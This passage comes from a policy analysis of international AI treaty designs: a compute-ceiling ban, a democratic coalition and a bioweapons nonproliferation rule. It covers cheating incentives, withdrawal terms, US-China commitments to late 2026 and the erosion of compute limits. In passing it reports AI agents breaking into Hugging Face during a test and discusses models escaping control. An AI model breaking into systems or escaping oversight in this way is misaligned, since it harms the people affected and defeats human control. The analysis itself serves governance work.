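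Deterrence and a ban fit together better, because a compute ceiling gives both sides the red line that MAIM lacks. For this reason, MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, at the concentration of chips or even their manufacture. A state that found a secret cluster could then point to a definite violation long before anyone had trained a dangerous model, and would have more time to try sanctions first.

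### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rivals would keep an AI agreement, as part of their work on security devices for chips. Each side can comply or secretly cheat. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and they race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to each side of an agreement that both keep. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1.
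- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a side wins the race if it cheats first, assuming no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. A state therefore complies as long as its expected gain from cheating is less than 1:

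U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as a lasting agreement and that a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then better than complying only if the cheater's chance of winning exceeds 74%, since 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. They think inspectors could probably detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance below 74%.

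The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 30% | 36% |

If inspectors detect cheating immediately, two equal rivals each have about a 50% chance of winning. In the last row, that chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile, so no amount of inspection would save the agreement. A government that accepts Amodei's view of AI as the main source of future military power would probably value winning at well above 1.5. The argument for a coalition therefore makes a ban harder to sustain.

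If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, no state gains by cheating, even one certain to win. By the condition above, this is true when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third if winning is worth 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2.

The same model can show whether a leading state would join. If the leading state has an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), slightly more than the agreement, so it would refuse. It would join if it thought the risk was above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions worth the difference. An agreement with the United States therefore depends more on persuading its leaders of the danger than on better inspections.

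A state that a coalition excludes has much less reason to comply. If accepting the coalition's lead means losing, compliance is worth 0, and even a 10% chance of winning the race is better. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since most governments would rather submit to a foreign power than have an AI destroy their country. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, an excluded state that fears catastrophe may prefer not to race. But the change also makes members of an equal agreement slightly more willing to cheat, lowering their limit from 74% to 68% if the other assumptions stay the same.

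Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states can cheat a little, or refuse one inspection, without immediately starting an all-out race, and that outcomes can lie anywhere between total victory and total defeat. They expect the general conclusion to hold despite these complications. They think members could recover from a small violation if the offending state temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections.

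Aarne and Petrie also compare inspections with chips that automatically block forbidden work. Inspections let the other side respond as soon as it discovers cheating, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. But everyone still has usable chips, so the agreement could suddenly collapse into a race. Automatic blocking prevents this, but a state that secretly found a way around it could gain a large lead while its rival's chips remained locked. They think inspections that work quickly would probably be more stable overall.

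### How limits end

Even a state that intends to comply will want to know how long the limits last. Finke, who calls a condition for loosening limits a "relaxation condition", surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. He found that none specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their drafters mainly wrote rules for individual states to withdraw. Some agreements set a duration, such as 15 years for the START nuclear treaty of 1991, but the end date didn't depend on whether the treaty had achieved its purpose.

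Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: the condition should hold only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
- Verifiability: members should be able to agree on whether it holds.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state should have a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- Precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

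He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that the members (NATO and China in his example) fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then grades the main candidates.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
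| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members set later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

No candidate is good on every criterion. A fixed time limit is easy to check, but the date isn't tied to safety, and companies can prepare in advance to race once it arrives. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate according to Epoch AI, quarterly sales would be almost 100 times higher after five years. The MIRI draft addresses this by letting its council cap annual chip production.

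A condition that requires a period without AI-related incidents could also give anyone who wanted to keep the limits a reason to cause an incident. A good record with weak models is also little evidence that stronger ones would be safe. A global development project would let members slow down together, but any state whose participation was essential could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

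Finke recommends deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the limits. The limits would take effect immediately and apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society, and AI systems that escape control. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. His precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer and agreed on binding limits two years later. Unlike the convention, his agreement would start with binding limits.

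An extension needs the members' agreement, so a government that wants to resume the race can block every proposal and wait for the five years to end. The MIRI draft has the opposite weakness, because one council member can keep the limits in place indefinitely. A drafter might combine the two approaches by extending the limits automatically for two years at a time, unless a large majority that includes states on both sides votes to loosen them.

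### Leaving early

Under the law of treaties, a member can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In rare cases, a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. Without a withdrawal clause, the other members would probably dispute any such claim.

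Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A state can also suspend its participation without withdrawing, as Russia did with the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. Drafters should therefore specify that suspending inspections has the same consequences as leaving.

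Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. In his scenario, a non-member that is far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but a developer has completed one frontier data centre in about four. He therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. That would be too long if construction became faster. If no outsider could build frontier AI, notice would be unnecessary and he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

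The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice before a state withdraws. (Finke gives six for the NPT, which is incorrect.) The MIRI draft requires twelve months because it is meant to protect the remaining members from the state that leaves, whereas Finke wants to protect a member that has to respond to an outsider. During those twelve months, the departing state must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even afterwards, the other members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

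Whether a departing state can still use its chips matters more than how much notice it gives. On the same assumptions as before, a state that left with 100,000 H100 chips could pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and reach 10^26 in twelve days. A government that leaves in order to race won't voluntarily destroy its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that let China and the United States disable each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries. Both would have to be in place before any state wanted to leave.

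A state's departure is less dangerous to a coalition that has supplied it with access to models rather than their weights, and with chips rather than chipmaking equipment. Under a bioweapons rule, a state could leave and let its companies publish their models the next day. The duty not to publish any covered model made during membership should therefore continue after withdrawal.

### A different test for each design

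A ban needs a test of whether it is safe to resume development. One option in Finke's paper is to ask a council of experts whether ending the limits would raise the risk of catastrophe. The experts might disagree with governments about which risks matter, so he also considers narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs, or fully explain how it reaches its answers.

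Practical tests are easier to carry out but can mislead. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If treaty members had relied on the first result, they would have relaxed their limits too early. Members could require several independent tests and relax the limits a little at a time, so that they could stop if a test proved wrong.

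A coalition needs a test for admission, but Finke's criteria conflict badly here. To measure accurately whether a government would abuse advanced AI, a test would have to examine that government's courts, police and elections, which would interfere deeply in its affairs. A test limited to chip security and safety rules would be easier to verify and accept, but it would miss repression.

Existing members may also delay a rival's admission for their own benefit. China applied to rejoin the world trading system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization only in 2001, after negotiations with individual members. A similar delay would make an offer of AI chips almost worthless. A coalition could reduce delays by publishing its standards in advance, setting a deadline for each decision and admitting countries in stages. It would also have to keep checking that its members qualify, because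 a democracy could stop being one after joining.

A list needs a test for removal. If members require certainty that a state has no secret programme, no state will ever leave the list, because inspectors can never rule one out. If a single government can veto removal, political rivalry may also keep states on the list. The UN's sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, which names people and organisations, has a better default. When its independent reviewer recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

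The members of a bioweapons rule could adopt this procedure and restore access gradually. A state that passed the first review would get supervised use of a model. It would receive the model's weights only after several more years without serious doubts.

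## What governments have accepted so far

No international agreement in force in December 2026 limits how capable a country's AI may become. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest to binding law. States that ratify it accept legal duties, mainly over how public authorities use AI. It sets no limit on training and lets governments exempt national security. Almost all other government promises are voluntary, and some were made only in remarks to journalists.

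### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China made their first joint promise about AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that human beings, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the commitment, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Neither side can check the other's command system, but the promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to let AI make that decision.

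Official talks between the US and China on AI safety stalled for about two years (Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026). They resumed in New York in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

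Both governments published the results of the visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's next exchange is due in November. The American text is almost the same but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind, and the White House said China had agreed to use it too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xinhua's English list uses "AI" throughout. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence now has to define the word carefully, because official American usage also applies it to ordinary chatbots.

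The two governments have therefore promised in writing to talk and to set up a channel. The published texts don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require either side to report anything in particular. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and are not arms control. It compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and lowered the risk of accidental escalation. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't limit weapons either. A working channel would still be useful under any of the three designs, because a government that detects something alarming needs a quick way to ask for an explanation before it responds.

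The November talks added little in writing. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's official account included one line on AI safety: the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account contained no specific safety mechanism. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, so the phrase does not yet commit either country to anything. At the same summit he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology.

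The most concrete result is an agreement that Bessent described in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He first said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later described the agreement as covering any "major military operation" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might not. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

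The US and Chinese governments may not want the Shenzhen agreement in writing. Both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, earlier in 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons is narrower than Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement but much better documented, so a negotiator would do better to build on that promise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

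### What American companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

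The accord is written but not legally binding, so a company could miss a deadline without breaking the law. It doesn't restrict foreign developers or give other governments a right to see the auditors' findings. Its main value for an international agreement may be the experience auditors gain. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose depends on auditors who can examine a frontier developer's models and security, and few people have done that work. If the audits go ahead, more people will have done it by the time anyone negotiates such a treaty.

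### What leaders said at the United Nations

Governments made one written commitment on control of AI during the UN General Assembly's opening week in September 2026. On 21 September, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway, about one in nine UN members, declared that humans must keep control of AI. The declaration is reported in Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on AI. The same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test.

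The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). He claimed that China held the same position. Hours later Xi, standing next to him, called for AI to remain under human control.

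The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg, Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. China could accept this starting point much more easily than the coalition of democracies in his June essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. A briefing creates no obligations, and incident reporting is the only one of these ideas with a counterpart in what Washington and Beijing agreed that week.

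### The deadline for red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviours and uses to prohibit, with robust enforcement. The organisers suggested bans on, for example, giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments.

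With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have announced nothing that meets this description. The United States and China had already accepted the line on nuclear weapons before the call, without enforcement. Their understanding on other military decisions is unwritten, and the declaration by the 22 countries states a principle but lacks the American government's support. The call may have helped make "human control" a phrase that leaders repeat. But governments can endorse human control while disagreeing about whether it requires a limit on training, a test before release, or only a person who can press a switch.

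### What China proposes

China's published position is nearly the opposite of proposals for a coalition of democracies. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China defended every country's right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. The same month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China presents the organization to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology."

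This proposal is wide in scope but low in severity. It offers poorer countries access and a voice, which the MIRI draft's two-member council does not, but it sets no limit on what anyone may train. China also has reasons to distrust safety talks. Before the September meeting, a social media account affiliated with its state broadcaster warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

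Beijing has nevertheless moved closer to the concerns behind a ban. Version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document from September 2026, explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI's full life cycle. Chinese developers are also disclosing more. Thorbecke's December column cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent evaluations of severe risks, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside test of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. A treaty mandating outside testing would therefore require some Chinese companies to continue a practice they recently began, but a training ceiling would require much more.

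### Lawmakers who want a ban

The most organised parliamentary demand for a ban is in Britain. On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in the United Kingdom. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham supporting the bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of all the largest parties. ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, published the letter.

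The signatories also want Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, beginning with "a coalition of the willing". At least at first, the ban would bind only the countries that volunteered, and it would not cover the leading developers unless the United States and China joined.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help. Only about one in twenty members of the two houses signed the letter. The signatories' seniority and range of parties make them harder to ignore than their number suggests, but Britain has not adopted their policy.

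Neither chamber of the US Congress has passed the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, introduced on 23 September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. By contrast, the bills to tighten chip controls on China are already part of the annual defence bill.

### What the polls measured

The public favours limits more than either government does. Three polls from 2025 covered different policies, so their results are not directly comparable.

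| Poll | Sample | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| FLI, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% |

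Only the British question was about an outright ban. FLI's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was proven safe, so it is better evidence of support for a conditional ban than for a permanent one. Gallup's 80% is the largest figure, but it measures support for the mildest policy, and the existing European rules might satisfy many of those respondents.

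The wording of the questions is a bigger source of doubt than sampling error, which is about two percentage points for a random sample of 2,000 people. ControlAI and FLI both campaign for the policies they asked about. People can also favour a ban without considering whether they would accept one if China carried on, or if the ban delayed a new cancer drug. All three polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have raised support. A government that wanted to negotiate a ban could probably find public backing for it, but the polls don't show that voters would punish a government that refused.

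### The case against slowing down

The most common argument against a slowdown is that a rival would take the lead. Trump said in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Bessent argues that American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. ABC News reported that even Amodei, when he announced a precautionary slowdown in September, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

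Others object that restriction itself can do harm. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more worried about concentrated power. He told the Security Council that when his company tried to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead. A rule that kept the strongest open models off the internet would have left his staff worse equipped to respond. His company hosts open models and would lose business under such a rule, but the episode still shows safeguards hindering a defender.

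The argument that a rival would pull ahead is a strong one against slowing down alone, as MIRI accepts. It is much weaker against a slowdown that both sides can verify, because then the rival slows down too. A government that expects to win may still prefer to race unless it thinks a catastrophe is likely, and Trump has given little sign that he thinks so.

China may also affect the pace of AI development less than American executives suggest. Thorbecke argued in a September column that American companies have put the most pressure on one another since ChatGPT appeared. Altman slowed his company's work in September, and told the Security Council that it had done so before and would again. If companies can slow down without losing their position to China, they have some room to do so without a treaty. But nobody has published enough about these slowdowns to show how long they lasted or what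 the company lost by them.

Both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but they hesitate because each has declared AI vital to global competition, according to Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute. ABC News quotes her as saying that this "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

### Which designs have a government behind them

| Commitment | Who made it | What they promised | Form | Nearest design |
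|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | US and China | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Written, in separate statements | None; it is a rule on use |
| AI Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | To talk, and to set up a channel | Written, not binding | None; it could support all three |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | US and China, according to Trump | Undefined | Spoken | None |
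| Military decisions, November 2026 | US and China, according to Bessent | Human involvement, at least in major operations | Spoken | None; it is a rule on use |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | US companies | Safety teams and outside auditors | Written, voluntary | Conditional treaty, inside one country |
| Declaration at the UN, September 2026 | 22 countries | AI stays under human control | Written declaration | A ban's aim without its prohibition |

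Legislators and campaigners support the proposed ban on superintelligence, and it has a good deal of public sympathy, but no major government backs it. The United States has rejected global rules, Britain has turned down a domestic ban, and China asks for human control without proposing to stop anyone's training. The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China, so support from smaller countries can't make up for the absence of those two.

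The coalition of democracies has the most government action behind it, though mostly from the United States, whose chip controls have legal force and already deny China the best hardware. The closest thing to a joint commitment is the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, in which the United States, Japan, South Korea and others pledged to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both ruled by monarchs, joined within weeks. The existing group is therefore closer to an American-led bloc of suppliers and customers than to Amodei's coalition, and its members have not promised to renounce AI-powered repression.

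No government has proposed a list of states that may not have bioweapons-capable models. Nearly all governments have renounced bioweapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2025 Trump promised the UN General Assembly an international effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but that system would look for weapons programmes and would not restrict who gets a model. Still, the bioweapons rule has met less official resistance than the ban or the coalition. Trump's objection to global schemes doesn't obviously apply to a deal among a few supplier states, and China's objection to exclusive groups would be much weaker if China were a founding member.

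## Testing the three designs on the same cases and combining them

This section tests the ban on superintelligence, the coalition of democracies and the bioweapons rule on the same four cases, because government support doesn't show whether a design would work. The results below assume that members join and mostly comply.

| Case | Ban on superintelligence | Coalition of democracies | Bioweapons rule |
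|---|---|---|---|
| A developer in a democracy loses control of its model | Prevents it for new models above the ceiling, misses existing ones | Mostly misses it, though safety tests may stop a release | Misses it |
| A non-democratic rival reaches the frontier | Lets the rival match today's frontier but not pass it | Delays it by months | Misses it by design |
| An open-weight model proves bioweapons-capable after release | Misses it, but holds back stronger successors | Misses it | Misses it, because the test before release has failed |
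| Better algorithms make a banned capability trainable below the compute threshold | Delays it while research restrictions hold | Misses it, and the members' lead shrinks | Still covers the model, but more developers can make one |

### What the results depend on

The ban does best against a loss of control, but only for models that nobody has trained yet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an existing model, and the MIRI draft would let the model's owner keep using it. If such a system escaped permanently, it could survive on a handful of chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded.

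Recapturing the model wouldn't be enough either. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with snapshots from earlier stages, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Other governments would have to monitor the developer indefinitely or trust that it had deleted every copy, whereas under a ban inspectors would at least already be on site.

A rival that is behind when a ban starts can catch up only by downloading an existing model, stealing one or finding more efficient training methods. The ban therefore roughly freezes the existing lead, which is currently a matter of months. A coalition also gains months, but once the rival catches up, the coalition has nothing left to withhold and no inspectors in the rival's laboratories. The bioweapons rule doesn't limit the rival's power, but if the rival is a founding member, it has to test its models for one serious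 danger.

All three designs fail once a dangerous open-weight model is out, because nobody can recall the weights. Only the bioweapons rule makes every frontier developer test for this danger beforehand. A drafter could reduce the risk by requiring developers to offer a new model over the internet for several months before publishing its weights. If outside researchers found a dangerous ability in that time, the developer could still withdraw the model.

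### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Let g be the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, a fixed limit of C FLOP permits what once took

C × g^t.

The MIRI draft assumes that g is 3. If so, after three years a developer could stay within the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP (10^24 × 3^3) at the start. That is well above 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

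The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only the initial training run. Most later estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured between 16 and 60 for models of 2023–2025, including refinement after the initial run, and gives a final estimate of about 20. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) puts g at around 10 for all training compute, including later refinement, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

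Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which appeared after Ho's article, is only about 1.6, but it holds the data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what developers improve. Tadepalli's figure of about 2.5 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mainly reflects the cost of running trained models, so drafters shouldn't use it in a rule about training.

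| g | Source | What 10^24 FLOP permits after three years | Years until it permits what once took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 4.1 × 10^24 | 9.8 |
| 3 | MIRI draft | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 10^27 | 2.0 |
| 20 | MIRI's later estimate | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 |

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. By Ho's best guess, developers could train equally capable models within two years under a ceiling a hundred times lower.

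Ho doesn't trust any single number, including his own. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and developers can tune models to the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. A tenfold yearly gain would also imply a millionfold difference between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out less than six years apart and have fairly similar designs. He suspects better data explains much of the gain.

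MIRI's results vary even more, with yearly factors from about 2 to 30,000 depending on the capability level. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable but still made a similar forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the critic expected someone to match it with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP by September 2026, a year after its release. The training compute needed would fall from nearly four times the draft's ceiling to less than a third of it.

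### Why a ceiling might last longer than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if nobody could train larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, switching from an older kind of network to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP but 26 at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few good ideas at larger scales, which a ceiling would stop. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft's ceiling.

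*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. It adds that researchers facing a permanent limit might learn to get more from small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

How long a ceiling holds back a capability also depends on whether anyone has already reached it. MIRI's high figures measure how fast developers catch up with existing models, and distillation makes catching up easier. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The MIRI draft leaves today's best models in use, so developers could use them to train smaller models that stay below the ceiling, unless inspectors exclude distillation from the list of approved methods. A ceiling should hold back superintelligence for longer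 than it holds back a bioweapons-capable model, because there is no existing superintelligence to distil.

### What protects the ceiling

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. On the same assumptions as before, such a cluster performs about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year. If some dangerous capability would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 before somebody could train it on those chips within a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, that takes ln 2,000 / ln g years, or 6.9 years if g is 3 and 3.3 years if g is 10.

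Cutting the hardware limit tenfold would add only one year if g is 10. Restricting research could add far more. If ten years of restricted research achieved only what one year does now, the 3.3 years would become 33. Scher's guess that a legal prohibition would leave 1–10% of the research is speculative, but a restriction nearly that effective would add more time than lowering the hardware limit.

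The research restrictions would fail if AI systems could replace the researchers. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development without extra chips or staff, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training compute would stop the loop. In a July report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell adds that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results might slow even millions of virtual researchers.

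The remaining option is to keep lowering the ceiling. If g is 10, the ceiling has to fall by about 17% every month to hold capability constant, so with yearly reviews it would be ten times too high by the next meeting. Members could agree on an automatic schedule, but if they assumed g was 10 and it was actually 2, the ceiling after three years would be 125 times lower than necessary. It would be safer to test the models that developers train legally and adjust the ceiling to the results. The MIRI draft gives its technical body the power to run such tests, though either council member could still veto a change to the ceiling.

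Better algorithms also weaken a coalition, because a rival needs fewer of the chips it can't buy, and faster progress shortens the lead that chips provide. Of the three designs, only the bioweapons rule has a threshold that doesn't become outdated, because it depends on what a model can do. But members would have more and more developers to watch, and eventually a listed state could train its own model.

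### A universal ceiling with nonproliferation below it

The MIRI draft already includes some nonproliferation measures, such as denying chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. A fuller combination would also control models that are legal under the ceiling but dangerous if certain actors obtained them. Every state would obey the ceiling. Developers would test models below it for biological risk, publish only those that pass and keep the rest from listed states.

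The two rules would support each other. Inspectors would already be reviewing every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they could add a biological test without much extra work. The ceiling would slow the arrival of stronger open-weight models, and the bioweapons rule would cover the existing closed models that the ban leaves in use. Together they would still miss open models that are already public.

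A coalition's chip denial is much harder to combine with a universal ceiling. China would have to help found and enforce the ceiling, and it has little reason to do so while other founders refuse to sell it chips. To combine the two, the coalition would have to sell chips to any state that accepts inspection, as Belfield proposed, and so give up its aim of keeping a lead.

Combining rules also creates a new way for them to fail, since a dispute over which states belong on the bioweapons list could end the agreement on the ceiling too. Two separate treaties with separate withdrawal clauses would reduce this danger, even if the same inspectors served both.

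### A protocol with four tiers

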